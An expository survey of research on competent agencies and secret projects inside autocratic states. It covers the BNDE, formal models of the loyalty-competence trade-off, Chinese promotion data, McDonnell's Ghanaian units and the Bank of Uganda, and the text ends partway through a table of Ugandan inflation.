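# Pockets of effectiveness: competent agencies and secret projects inside autocratic states

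## What a pocket of effectiveness is, and why autocracies make it surprising

A pocket of effectiveness is a public organisation that does its job relatively well in a state whose other organisations mostly perform badly. Development researchers use the term for tax offices, central banks and development banks, but it also fits some weapons and technology projects in autocracies. Transparency International ranked Russia 135th in its Corruption Perceptions Index for 2017, yet Gel’man (2018), in *Exceptions and Rules*, counts the central bank among the Russian state's real achievements. The Soviet Union, whose bureaucracy was notoriously inefficient, built an atomic bomb, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first human into orbit in 1961.

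The puzzle is why rulers who give posts to relatives and cronies also create such organisations, or at least leave them alone.

### Offices as possessions

Under patrimonial rule, the ruler hands out public offices as personal favours. Officials treat their offices "as possessions rather than positions", a phrase from the political scientist Robert Jackson that Hout (2014) quotes in *Neopatrimonialism and Development*. They live off the income from their offices and spend part of it on the people who keep them in power. Researchers call this rule "neopatrimonial" when it operates behind modern formal institutions. The country has ministries, budgets and a civil service code, and officials use them to distribute favours.

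Patrimonial rule varies in degree. Hout adopts Daniel Bach's distinction between states that are patrimonial throughout and states where patrimonial practice coexists with some capacity to make public policy, and expects pockets of effectiveness almost only in the second kind. This is because a thoroughly patrimonial state can usually survive only on oil, customs duties or foreign aid, so its rulers do not have to answer to taxpayers. Where the ruler needs taxes, accountability is stronger and agencies have more room to claim autonomy. This argument is about ordinary public services, and it is much less clear that it holds for a project the ruler wants for his own protection, since oil money can also pay for a laboratory.

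A personalist regime is an autocracy in which one person, rather than a party or an army, controls appointments and policy. "Personalist" describes who holds power, whereas "patrimonial" describes what offices are used for. The two often go together, but elected governments also hand out jobs as favours, and a dictator can in principle have an orderly civil service.

The German sociologist Max Weber contrasted patrimonial administration with rational-legal bureaucracy, in which officials get their posts through expertise, work under written rules within a hierarchy, and keep their private interests out of the job. In an afterword to the volume *Pockets of Effectiveness*, Strauss (2023) observes that this model seemed the best way to attract and keep both loyalty and competence, provided that the state's work consisted largely of things officials could standardise and count, such as revenue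 collected against the cost of collecting it, or kilometres of road surfaced.

An autocrat has more trouble getting subordinates who are both able and loyal. Able subordinates do the ruler's work better, but they are also better placed to see when he is weak and to help a rival or become one. A ruler who fears for his position therefore has reason to appoint people who are safer but less able. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have modeled this choice formally.

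The evidence on whether competent agencies are rarest under autocrats is mixed. *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa* (Hickey, 2019) reviews earlier studies and reports some evidence that pockets are more likely to last where one group dominates politics, and that sharper competition for power makes them hard to protect. A secure ruler can wait for results and turn away allies who want jobs and contracts. The economist Thandika Mkandawire finds this argument troubling because it implies that democratic politics undermines good administration. Hickey argues that regime type matters less than the political settlement, meaning the distribution of power among a country's elite groups and the bargain that keeps it stable. Concentrated power would then give a ruler the means to shield an able organisation but also leave him with the most to lose if its people turned on him.

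### What counts as effective

The usual definition of a pocket of effectiveness comes from *The politics of public sector performance* (Roll 2014), a volume of case studies edited by Michael Roll. He defines it as a public organisation that is relatively good at providing the goods and services in its official mandate, although effective provision "is not the norm" in its surroundings. Whether an organisation qualifies therefore depends on both how well it fulfils its own mandate and how its peers in the same state perform.

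Judging an agency by whether it fulfils its mandate leaves out whether the mandate is a good one. Hickey cites Angola's oil administration, which did its immediate job well while serving a predatory elite. A weapons programme that delivers its weapon likewise succeeds by this measure. Effectiveness is also relative, because an agency is compared with others in the same state. Rwanda's finance ministry and revenue authority stand out within a state that generally functions, which is a different achievement from standing out in one that does not.

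Scholars disagree about which organisations count as pockets of effectiveness. Hout would include private firms whose activity benefits the wider public. Hickey, reading Roll's definition more strictly, notes that it excludes non-governmental organisations and one-off projects. Roll distinguishes pockets from the semi-autonomous "executive agencies" that foreign donors promoted from the 1990s. His 2011 conference paper, *Can ‘Pockets of Effectiveness’ trigger public sector transformation in Africa?*, describes those agencies as deliberate creations with outside backing, generous funding and considerable formal autonomy. Several studies found that they performed well at first and then declined. Pockets usually have domestic origins, sometimes in odd political accidents, and not all of them have ample money or legal independence, so formal autonomy is evidently not what makes them effective.

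Pockets are hard to identify. Hickey's research project surveyed experts in each country to identify high-performing public organisations, then studied up to four of them in depth. Nearly all the organisations the experts named were finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities. Strauss asks whether these really are the best performers or just the easiest to see. The question is fair because such a survey records reputation, and an agency that publishes revenue figures is more likely to earn a reputation than one whose existence is secret. Hickey also points out that older studies mostly examined cases chosen because they had succeeded. Such studies cannot show whether failed organisations had the same features.

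### From Brazil's development bank to comparative research

The idea began in Brazil, where people spoke of *bolsões de eficiência*, or pockets of efficiency. From 1937 the dictator Getúlio Vargas set up semi-autonomous agencies tied directly to the presidency, with funds outside the regular budget. He put technical experts in charge and encouraged them to appoint others like themselves. In 1952, when he was an elected president, he added a national development bank, the BNDE. He placed it outside the federal bureaucracy to make it harder for politicians to spend its money on their parties.

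Barbara Geddes's 1990 work on the bank, the starting point for most later research, traced what happened next, and Hout retells it. President Juscelino Kubitschek, in office until 1961, insulated the bank and a set of similar agencies. They met targets for electricity, oil refining, roads and wheat, and industrial production doubled, which Hout credits to the development plans that the bank financed and policed. João Goulart, who came to power soon afterwards, withdrew the protection and returned the agencies to ordinary patronage. They became less competent, based their decisions on political rather than economic criteria, and performed worse. Kubitschek had been the bank's protector, the powerful figure who shields an organisation from patronage, party and police, and the bank lost that protection after he left office. He was also an elected president, which fits poorly with the view, which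 Hickey takes from several observers of Brazil, that such agencies were protected under Vargas's authoritarian regime and lost that protection when multi-party politics returned.

Peter Evans looked at the state as a whole. He contrasted "developmental" states, which encourage long-term private investment, with "predatory" ones, which take so much and return so little that they hinder growth. He placed a less clearly defined group between them. His later phrase "embedded autonomy" describes officials who are free of patronage but keep close ties to the businesses they deal with.

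By 2008 the case studies had produced so many explanations that Leonard (2008) compiled an inventory of them in *Where are 'pockets' of effective agencies likely in weak governance states*, which appeared in a journal two years later. He grouped them into five sets. Two concern the organisation itself: its leadership and management, and its function. The other three concern its surroundings: political processes, political institutions, and the underlying political economy, by which he means the material interests and power of social groups. The sets can complement each other, but some of their hypotheses conflict. On one hypothesis, leadership and management largely determine how effective an organisation is; on another, the political economy eventually overrides every other cause. These cannot both be true as stated, and an inventory alone cannot establish which is right.

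Roll's 2014 volume analysed cases from Nigeria, China, Brazil, Suriname and the Middle East within one framework. According to Green's 2020 review of the book, *Why do some bits of the State function*, powerful heads of state typically created these organisations for a task they cared about and appointed technocrats from outside politics to run them. The chances of success were best when the ruler had few serious challengers and acted within about two years of taking office. Green also mentions a split in staffing, with a loyal senior team at the top and standardised recruitment on merit below, at better pay than the civil service average. Rulers still had to choose between loyalty and competence, but they could choose differently at different levels of one organisation. Since Roll's volume, the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell has studied how such agencies work internally, and Hickey's project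 has compared them across five African countries.

### Routine agencies and strategic enclaves

Almost all of this research concerns routine agencies, which collect taxes, manage money, regulate food and drugs or lend for development, year after year. A strategic enclave is a pocket of effectiveness that the ruler sets up for one project thought vital to security or survival, such as a nuclear weapon, a missile, an advanced chip or an AI system. Roll's definition, read strictly, excludes many enclaves because they are one-off projects. Historians of science and scholars of weapons proliferation have written about enclaves mostly without reference to the research on agencies.

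Gel’man is one of the few to connect the two. He treats the Soviet space programme, which grew out of the rocket side of the arms race, as a "pocket of efficiency" in Geddes's sense. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, persuaded the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to make human spaceflight a personal priority, and Khrushchev funded it against fierce resistance from the military. After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, the programme's plans shifted towards military uses and crewed missions lost priority. Until the Soviet collapse, engineers mainly refined designs from Korolev's time. Gel’man sees the same pattern in other Russian successes. A leader's patronage and concentrated resources bring quick, visible results, but little of the success spreads to other organisations, and the project declines once the leader or his priorities change.

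He also argues that such projects are part of bad government rather than exceptions to it, because a leader who governs badly needs a few spectacular successes to show at home and abroad. Projects without a leader's backing can fail. *Sputnik V*, an article on Russia's coronavirus vaccine signed V. G., describes the Soviet plan for a national computer network to manage the economy. The plan had able promoters and the support of the central statistical directorate but no patron at the top, and it failed to get through the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

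Some findings about tax offices should also apply to bomb projects. Strauss argues that an organisation with little contact with society can more easily resist people who want favours, and a secret laboratory has less contact than any finance ministry. In both settings, it also matters how useful the organisation is to the regime's survival. Strauss's historical case is the Salt Inspectorate of Republican China, a tax service under joint Chinese and foreign management that lasted, under various names, from 1913 to 1949. It recruited by examination and kept nepotism out. The Nationalist government disliked it and abolished it in 1927–28, but then restored it because it needed the salt revenue. The inspectorate, for its part, accepted political appointees at the top.

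Other findings depend on features that enclaves lack. Tax and finance produce figures every month or quarter, so superiors can spot failure early, and officials mostly agree on both the goal and how to reach it. A nuclear test gives an equally clear result, but it may come only after years in which the ruler has had to rely on what the scientists tell him, and the scientists may disagree about the method. Strauss also finds that successful agencies have goals they have the capacity to reach. China's finance ministry copied the Salt Inspectorate's model for a new income tax division and recruited young, keen, well-trained staff, but the division failed. Without payroll reporting it could tax only civil servants, and the government quietly dropped the policy. A ruler sets up a strategic enclave because its goal is beyond what the state can already do, so by Strauss's reasoning many should fail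 however good their staff are.

The danger to the ruler also differs. A well-run revenue service brings in money and seldom threatens the ruler's hold on power. Weapons designers may know things that a domestic rival or a foreign government would pay for, which improves their outside option (what they could get by leaving or by serving another ruler). The preference for loyal people should therefore be strongest in the projects where incompetence does the most harm.

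The evidence on enclaves is also thinner and more lopsided. Strauss judged that only the military and internal security mattered more to the Chinese state in the 1930s than the agencies she studied, but she could not get solid documentation on either, in the late 1980s or since. Outsiders tend to learn about secret projects from archives, inspectors and memoirs, often after the regime has fallen or abandoned the project. Successes are also easier to see than failures, because a successful test is hard to miss but a laboratory that closes after ten wasted years may leave no public trace.

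## Formal models of why rulers pass over able people

A ruler can have good reason to pass over able people, because he may have to choose between able subordinates and safe ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this choice in a 2011 article, *Dictators and Their Viziers*. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

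### The price of a vizier

The players in the model are a ruler, an enemy who wants to overthrow him, and a vizier, or close adviser. The enemy is strong with probability q and otherwise weak, and the ruler cannot tell which. Precautions would save him from a strong enemy but would be wasted on a weak one, so he hires the vizier at a wage w to judge the enemy's strength. The enemy offers the vizier a bribe to report that a strong enemy is weak.

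The vizier stays loyal if the bribe is no larger than

L = w[1 + (1−θ)(1−q)/q],

where θ is his skill, from 0 to 1. To see where this comes from, suppose the vizier never misses a strong enemy but mistakes a weak one for strong with probability 1−θ. When he thinks the enemy is strong, the chance that he is right is q/[q + (1−θ)(1−q)]. If he takes the bribe and is right, the enemy wins and he collects. If he is wrong, the ruler survives and he gets nothing. Loyalty pays w in either case. The two choices are worth the same when the bribe equals w divided by the chance that he is right, and that quotient is L.

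The table below shows the results for a wage of 1 and q = 0.5. The last column uses the same formula to find the wage at which each vizier would refuse a bribe of 1.8.

| Skill θ | Chance he is right when he thinks the enemy strong | Largest bribe he refuses (L) | Wage needed to refuse a bribe of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The ablest vizier takes the smallest bribe to betray the ruler, and the ruler must pay him the most to stay loyal. All three viziers are equally greedy, but the ablest can tell when he would gain by changing sides, while an incompetent one who takes a bribe is only guessing that he will.

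The ruler therefore chooses a less able vizier when the enemy has more to spend on bribes or is more likely to be strong. He chooses an abler one when needless precautions would do him more harm, because skill in this model is mostly the ability to recognise false alarms. The trade-off disappears when the enemy is too poor to bribe any vizier. If the enemy can raise only 0.8, for example, every vizier on a wage of 1 will refuse, so the ruler may as well hire the best.

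Sonin called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a column in The Moscow Times, and warned that such models are often impractical for precise estimates. It is useful for showing the direction of an effect and which assumption produces it. Here the assumption is that competence means skill at judging how much danger the ruler is in. That fits a security chief or a chief of staff better than an engineer, who may be able to design a warhead without being able to judge threats to the ruler. If the two skills are separate, the bribe model gives no reason to prefer a bad engineer.

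### Why repression makes advisers worse

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, put a similar choice inside a game that runs over many rounds. In each round the ruler is either vulnerable or safe. He can choose a costly safe policy or a free but risky one, and he loses power only if he is vulnerable and takes the risk. His adviser's signal is right with probability θ, from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1, and can err in either direction. The ruler does not know what reward R his adviser could expect from the opposition. An adviser who receives a signal of danger conceals it if

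R > w + [(1−q)(1−θ)/(qθ)](w + π),

where π is the punishment for a lie that the ruler survives to discover. With w and π both at 1 and q at 0.5, the threshold is 3 for an adviser who is only guessing, about 1.22 for one who is right nine times in ten, and 1 for one who is always right. In that last case the term containing π drops out. A perfectly informed adviser lies only when he knows the ruler will fall, so no threat of punishment deters him. Terror works best on people who are unsure of their ground.

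A ruler can fall because his adviser misses a danger or hides it. Abler advisers miss fewer dangers but have more to gain from hiding the ones they see. They also save the ruler money because they call for the safe policy less often. Egorov and Sonin prove that the ruler picks a less able adviser as the gap widens between what he gets from winning and what he gets from losing. He will accept some risk of betrayal for better advice if he expects a comfortable retirement after losing power, but not if he expects to be executed.

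Whether a ruler expects to be executed if he loses power depends partly on whether he has executed rivals. In the model, a ruler who has executed one rival always executes the next, because his reputation is already lost. A newcomer who defeats such a ruler executes him for fear of what he would do if he returned to power, provided the defeated ruler is unlikely to die soon of natural causes. One execution therefore raises the stakes of every later contest, and rulers choose less able advisers when the stakes are higher. The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner represses, but it has a peaceful one only under some conditions. Advisers in the peaceful equilibrium are at least as able as those in the repressive one. Where leaders repress, they choose less able advisers the more effectively repression prevents challenges.

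This model allows two exceptions. One is a ruler who could lose power and live, which is more likely early in a reign. In the case studies in Roll's volume, rulers who acted soon after taking office likewise fared better. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge a late case, the technocrats who reformed Spain's economy under Francisco Franco in 1957–59, but point out that repression had fallen drastically by then. The other exception is a council. When the ruler consults two advisers instead of one, each needs a larger reward before he will lie, because he is less sure that the enemy will win. The ruler can then choose more able advisers, although higher stakes still lead him to choose weaker ones.

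Their historical evidence is only illustrative. They mention that Vladimir Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and they list disastrous decisions by Nicholas II, Hitler, Saddam Hussein and the Argentine junta that invaded the Falklands. They picked these cases because the decisions turned out badly, so the cases cannot show how often repressive rulers with docile advisers decide well. Studies of why agencies succeed have a similar fault, because their cases were picked for turning out well.

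### Where else a subordinate could go

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, built a model around the subordinate's outside option, which is the chance that a new ruler will hire him if the current one falls. The subordinate decides how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. He also does a separate job, such as running economic policy, and may or may not be good at it.

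In Zakharov's model, competence means ability at the job itself, so it applies to engineers better than the vizier model does. Less able subordinates are still more loyal, probably because a new ruler would have less use for them. Rulers who care about economic results hire abler people and therefore stay in power for less time. Rulers in the model hire less able people more often when competence brings them little or when they give more weight to the future.

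That last result seems to conflict with the suggestion, reported in Hickey's review, that a secure ruler protects good organisations because he can wait for results. In Zakharov's model, a patient ruler cares more about his future in power, and so puts more weight on surviving. The two claims are compatible if security and patience are separate, because security makes an able subordinate less dangerous, while patience makes the ruler less willing to accept any given danger. The ruler most inclined to hire able people would then be one who is in little danger, or one who urgently needs a result.

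If Zakharov is right that able people are disloyal because they have somewhere else to go, a ruler could make them more loyal by taking away their passports, keeping their names secret and making himself their only possible employer. But Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, observe that quitting a dictator's service may mean prison or death, and that a subordinate's only alternative is then often to attempt a coup. Trapping a general therefore makes him more dangerous, whereas trapping a physicist, who has no troops, probably does make him less of a threat, though it may not make him work well.

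In their model, which is still work in progress, the threat comes from the agent himself. He may seize power, become the ruler and then face the same problem with an agent of his own. The ruler can also decide to have no right-hand man at all. Gehlbach names the three outcomes after historical figures:

- Under the "Idi Amin Principle", the ruler governs alone, as Amin did in Uganda for eight years, often serving as his own defence minister. This is likely when the ruler is incompetent, since he would have to share too much to keep a deputy from overthrowing him, or when holding office is very lucrative.
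- Under the "Molotov Principle", named after Stalin's long-serving deputy, the ruler wants someone able enough to be useful but not so able that keeping him in his place costs too much.
- Under the "Atatürk Principle", abler rulers hire abler agents. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and strategist. Gehlbach thinks such pairings rare, because the right person also has to be available at the right time.

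According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Models of Autocracy* (2026), able agents are more tempted to rebel partly because they would be better at preventing coups once in power. It also states that incompetent rulers with high "natural" rents from office are the most likely to rule alone. On this account, oil income makes an incompetent ruler more afraid of anyone able to run the laboratory it pays for. Such a ruler loses what a deputy would have produced, though AI systems might reduce that loss if they could do the deputy's work.

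### Whether a foreign enemy helps

In the vizier model, a stronger enemy leads the ruler to choose a less able adviser. McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) reaches almost the opposite result for armies, which become more loyal when the external threat is grave. Officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the foreign enemy themselves, so a coup becomes less attractive as that enemy grows stronger. This result challenges the usual inference that rulers in danger must choose between the risk of foreign defeat and the risk of a coup, because an army strong enough to protect the state is strong enough to seize it. As Egorov and Sonin describe the model, the ruler appoints the ablest general he can find and disciplines him by keeping him short of funds.

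The models disagree because Egorov and Sonin assume the enemy would reward a traitor, while McMahon and Slantchev assume it would attack whoever is in charge. Stalin had purged much of the Red Army's senior command in 1937–38, but after Germany invaded in June 1941, he had some of the surviving officers released from prisons and camps and gave them commands. If he had feared above all that the Germans would buy his generals, the invasion was the worst time to reinstate these officers. But an officer who turned on Stalin that summer would still have faced the German army, and Stalin needed people who could fight.

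In his 2022 work on the same dilemma, Jack Paine emphasises whether a threat endangers the whole elite, because officers who would fall with the regime have little reason to betray it. A 2019 version of his argument is less hopeful about one such threat, revolution. As Liu (2024) summarises it in *Loyalty-Competence Tradeoff 2.0*, professional soldiers have wide ties to society and may refuse to fire on crowds, so a ruler who faces a revolution ends up preferring a personal guard. Against lesser threats, a loyal but less efficient force is good enough, so the ruler faces no dilemma.

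A weapons laboratory doesn't fully fit either case. Rulers don't ask its staff to fire on crowds, so Paine's reason for distrusting professionals doesn't apply. But the foreign power that makes the ruler want the weapon may also be the most eager to recruit its builders, and it can offer them money and a new life abroad. A grave foreign threat should therefore make rulers both more willing to hire able scientists and more anxious to keep them from leaving.

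The exception may also be temporary. Liu reports a study of Mao's China in which Ying Bai and Titi Zhou argue that autocrats choose able subordinates when the benefit is high, as in civil war or economic crisis, and replace large numbers of them with mediocre loyalists once things are stable.

### Experts with no political base

Rulers can also try to avoid the trade-off by looking for people who are able but politically weak. In a 2022 book that Liu draws on, the political scientist Victor Shih described how Mao purged experienced revolutionary comrades and promoted political novices, who had no other strongman to turn to. The novices posed little threat to him, but many were not good at governing. Liu's "weak experts" combine the same political weakness with professional skill.

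Liu's master's thesis at the University of Chicago tests the idea on the party secretaries and governors of Chinese provinces from 2013 to 2022, under Xi Jinping. Liu counts an official as an expert if he studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics and worked in the field before entering government, and as weak if he had no tie to the factions of Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. Liu judges these ties by who led the party when the official first reached provincial or ministerial rank. By this measure, Yuan Jiajun, who became governor of Zhejiang in 2017, had no such tie, while Sun Zhengcai, whom Hu's leadership made agriculture minister in 2006, did.

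Liu finds that two years after a weak expert took up his post, the province registered more high-tech patents and got more out of government investment in high-tech industry. These provinces' annual work reports also contained more phrases praising Xi's ideology. By 2022 weak experts outnumbered the other provincial leaders in the data.

The idea is more persuasive than Liu's test of it. Liu's measure counts an official as having no earlier patron if Xi's leadership was the first to promote him. Such an official is likely to owe his career to Xi, and his loyalty may come from that rather than from having no network of his own. Part of the rise in the number of these officials also follows from the definition, because the longer Xi rules, the fewer officials remain who reached high rank before him. Praise in an official report is also weak evidence of loyalty, since an ambitious official who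 meant to desert Xi at the first opportunity would write the same phrases.

The logic still fits the models. In Gehlbach's terms, a politically weak expert can produce a great deal for the ruler but would do badly in a coup. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, he may be poor at judging palace politics, and the opposition may have little to offer him. But political weakness does not stop a foreign employer from recruiting him. Scientists, such as the physicists Stalin needed for his atomic bomb, often have few political followers at home and are in high demand abroad.

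### What Chinese promotion records show

Most of the statistical tests come from China, where the party-state leaves unusually full records of careers. Mattingly assembled data on more than 10,000 appointments in the People's Liberation Army for *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2022; final version 2024). He measured loyalty by officers' factional ties to the country's leaders, and tested how the weight of loyalty and experience changed with the threats those leaders faced. Ties are key to promotion throughout, but leaders generally try to balance them against professionalism, favouring loyal officers under domestic threat and experienced ones under foreign threat. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced all the main results from his data. In their summary, personal ties matter most under domestic threat, and combat experience matters only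 under foreign threat.

This is the best evidence that the exception for foreign threats is real, and it supports McMahon and Slantchev's account of armies over a simple reading of the vizier model. It also suggests that the exception is narrow, since Chinese leaders seem to give combat experience little weight when the country faces no foreign threat.

Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, studied civilian provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009. The 2013 version, *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, measured performance by the province's economic growth and connections by whether the official had once worked in the same branch of government as a top politician. The economists found that connections and performance reinforce each other in promotion, whereas a pure trade-off would predict that rulers promote connected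 mediocrities and hold back able outsiders. In a VoxEU column, they explained that connections do not secure an official's future if his record is poor, and that a fine record without connections does not get him to the top.

Jia and colleagues offer an explanation in which the trade-off between loyalty and ability remains, but mainly for people the ruler has not worked with. In their explanation, working together makes a junior official loyal to his senior, so the senior can promote him for his ability without risking his own position. In the vizier model, this is equivalent to a lower chance that the enemy can offer the vizier anything attractive. Jia and colleagues found the pattern stronger where the provincial leader was younger relative to his patron, and they call their theory only one plausible interpretation. Egorov and Sonin cite the same study as confirming the trade-off, which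 is fair only in the sense that connections cannot solve a loyalty problem unless there is one.

If this is right, an autocrat's constraint is the number of able people he has reason to trust. He can draw provincial governors from a large pool of officials with long shared careers. But he may find only a handful of people in the country who can design a reactor or an advanced chip, and he is unlikely to have worked with any of them.

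The data also track promotions only among officials who had already reached a high rank, and leaders may have weeded out able but untrusted people long before then. They come from a state with a strong party, whereas the models predict the worst appointments in personalist regimes.

An official's rank also seems to matter. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, proposed that economic performance counts for more at lower levels of government than at higher ones, which would let a regime get growth from its local officials without promoting potential challengers to the top. Green noted the same division between senior and junior posts inside the agencies in Roll's volume. Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *Networks of coercion*, mapped ties across China's civilian and military elite from 1927 to 2014, using more than 117,000 postings of 34,140 officers. They found that strong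 military ties improved a civilian's chances of reaching the Central Committee, the party's wider leadership body, but harmed his chances of reaching the Politburo Standing Committee at its top, particularly if he was outside the leader's own network. The chief engineer of a secret project works well below that level, but the minister or general who protects the project may not. Success that makes the engineer more valuable to the ruler can therefore make the protector look like a rival.

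## Effective agencies in African states

Promotion records show whom rulers choose, but not what happens inside an organisation once able people work there. The best evidence on that comes from African economic agencies, because researchers can visit them and interview their staff, which they could hardly do at a secret laboratory. Researchers can also partly check what the staff say against published figures for inflation or oil output.

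### Scattered and clustered staff

In *Patchwork Leviathan*, McDonnell (2020) argues that where trained staff, money and knowledge of how a bureaucracy should run are all scarce, the state too often spreads them thinly and gets little for them. If enough of them are concentrated in one part of the state, she says, that part can become highly effective while the organisations around it stay the same.

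A state can get more good work from its able officials by concentrating them in one department than by spreading them out. Suppose five departments each need five officials to produce a budget forecast, and one bad contribution spoils it. Five of the twenty-five officials are able and get their part right 95% of the time, while the others do so half the time. With one able official in each department, a forecast is sound about 6% of the time. With all five in one department, that department's forecasts are sound about 77% of the time and the other departments' about 3%, so the state gets about three times as many sound forecasts from the same people.

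Grouping able officials together raises total output only if their work depends on one another's. If each official handled his own tax files, grouping the able ones would not change the total. Clustering should therefore matter most for tasks such as designing a reactor, where one bad component can ruin the rest.

McDonnell's own argument is more about habits than arithmetic. A dozen officials who follow the rules can set the norm in an office that runs on favours, where one alone would be an oddity. *Bureaucrats at Work* (DeMattee 2021), a review of her book, says that managers who want to keep such a group going have to choose its members, build a subculture of impartial and effective work, and guard the team against outsiders who would undermine it. Many members have an educational background that McDonnell calls "dual habitus". They took a first degree at a leading local university, which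 gives them credibility and connections at home, and then an advanced degree abroad, where they gained technical skill. The foreign degree presumably also improves their job prospects outside the agency.

Opalo, in *Patchwork Leviathans*, quotes the abstract of a 2017 article in which McDonnell calls these groups "interstitial", meaning that they occupy gaps in a state that mostly runs on patronage. According to the abstract, they invert standard features of Weber's bureaucracy, and so differ from well-run Western organisations as well as from the agencies around them. For example, Weber's bureaucracy recruits by impersonal rules, but the Ghanaian groups need managers with wide personal discretion over who joins, presumably because the official channels would send them people chosen for their connections. Patrons use the same discretion to appoint relatives, so the results depend heavily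 on who holds it.

Insiders in Ghana also need more commitment than officials in a Weberian state, who can follow procedure without much thought because everyone around them does the same. For these insiders, according to McDonnell's conference abstract *Patchwork Leviathan* (2016), the bureaucratic ethos is a cause that takes "heroic commitment". They also cannot isolate themselves, since they still depend on the rest of the state for some of what they need.

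McDonnell spent nearly two years on fieldwork in West Africa, and DeMattee counts a hundred interviews. Her main cases are four Ghanaian units:

- the commercial courts, which settle business disputes;
- the broadband monitoring units of the telecommunications regulator;
- the Policy Analysis and Research Division of the finance ministry;
- the Bank of Ghana's department for monetary policy analysis and financial stability.

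She chose them because they were unusually effective and honest, and compared each with a unit doing similar work inside the same parent organisation. This improves on studying successes alone, because a minister, legal status or pay scale that both units share cannot explain why only one works well. The comparison is less helpful if powerful people protect only one unit because they need what it produces.

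All four units also employ people with specialised training, so the theory might apply only to experts. McDonnell tested this against cases with different functions from Nigeria, mid-twentieth-century Kenya and Brazil, and early twentieth-century China, the setting of the Salt Inspectorate. Her 2017 article also used the nineteenth-century United States. These historical comparisons are wide-ranging but short, and DeMattee considers it an open question whether the theory needs a particular kind of task or expertise. The detailed evidence also comes from Ghana, a democracy where governments lose elections. The managers McDonnell studied there did not work for a ruler who might see a talented subordinate as a future usurper.

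### Five countries and their political settlements

Hickey's comparative project looks first at the ruler and his allies, then at the work group. According to Hickey, the researchers chose Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia to represent different political settlements, and added Kenya later. ESID (2016), the Manchester research centre behind the project, classifies Rwanda and Uganda as "dominant" settlements, in which one group holds power, and Ghana, Kenya and Zambia as "competitive" ones. Governments in the competitive settlements can lose elections, so only the Rwandan and Ugandan cases are evidence about autocracies.

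The researchers used expert surveys to identify effective agencies, and they explain each agency's performance by the interaction between the national political settlement and the agency's policy field. In ESID's summary, the results agree with earlier evidence that concentrated power helps pockets of effectiveness last. After comparing Uganda with Rwanda, the researchers concluded that even under a dominant leader, elites will support capable agencies as part of wider state-building only if they see a threat from the social groups on which their power rests.

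In the vizier model, by contrast, greater danger leads a ruler to choose less competent advisers. Both findings can hold, because an unhappy population cannot bribe an adviser as a rich rival can, and better government may calm people.

Protection can also survive competition for power. Ghana's Cocoa Board has stayed protected under successive governments of different parties because cocoa is one of the state's main sources of foreign exchange, which every ruling coalition needs. By contrast, the Ghana National Petroleum Corporation, which Hickey also discusses, had mixed fortunes as governments changed. *The politics of governing oil effectively*, by Hickey, Abdulai and colleagues, found that Uganda had governed its new oil somewhat more in line with the national interest than democratic Ghana had.

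Elites do not always protect what the country most needs. In Uganda, the president and many ministers own cattle, and dairy farming has received more official attention than fishing, although fishing makes up 7–8% of the economy, according to Hickey. Nigeria's agency against human trafficking owed its existence to the personal interest of the vice-president's wife.

Rulers may also want some parts of the state to work less well than others. DeMattee reviews a 2020 book on Kenya by the political scientist Mai Hassan, who used archives to reconstruct some fifteen thousand postings of about two thousand administrators over fifty years. Under autocratic rule, leaders who wanted coercion in hostile districts sent loyal officials without local ties there, and they posted officials of doubtful loyalty where those officials could do the least harm. Hassan had to infer officials' ethnicity from their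 surnames, and she studied where people served rather than how well agencies performed. Still, her account suggests that rulers facing a trade-off between loyalty and competence lose less by reassigning able people than by dismissing them, as long as the state has posts where disloyalty does not matter. Reassignment would be harder within a secret weapons project, which has few such posts.

### The rise and decline of the Bank of Uganda

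Uganda's central bank is an example of a protected agency whose ruler began to need something else from it. *The politics of central banking in Uganda* (Hickey and Matsiko, 2023) traces the bank from its founding in 1966 to early 2019, using official statistics and about forty interviews with senior staff and outside experts.

Staff at Uganda's central bank received good salaries on time even under Idi Amin, long before the bank performed well. During his rule, the government regularly broke the legal limit on what it could borrow from the bank, and Amin allegedly had the governor murdered in 1972 for refusing to print money.

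Yoweri Museveni, who took power in 1986 after years of civil war, at first changed little. The central bank released money to ministries based on predicted revenue, and prices soared. During a fiscal crisis in early 1992, Emmanuel Tumusiime-Mutebile, a senior official and former Marxist economist, persuaded the president to limit each month's spending to the cash available by comparing fiscal indiscipline with indiscipline in an army. One official recalled that price rises stopped within three months. Reforms in 1993 gave the bank autonomy, and the 1995 constitution put it beyond the control of "any person or authority". Mutebile became governor in 2001.

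The table shows inflation, the usual measure of a central bank's work, at four points in this history.

| Period | Relations between the president and the bank | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–89 | Government borrows freely from the bank | 191% a year on average |
| 1995–2005 | President supports a 5% target | 4.9% a year on average |
| 2011 | Bank raises cash for election-year spending | 18.6% for the year, with a peak of 30.5% |
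| 2016 | Bank raises interest rates before the election | 5.5% for the year |

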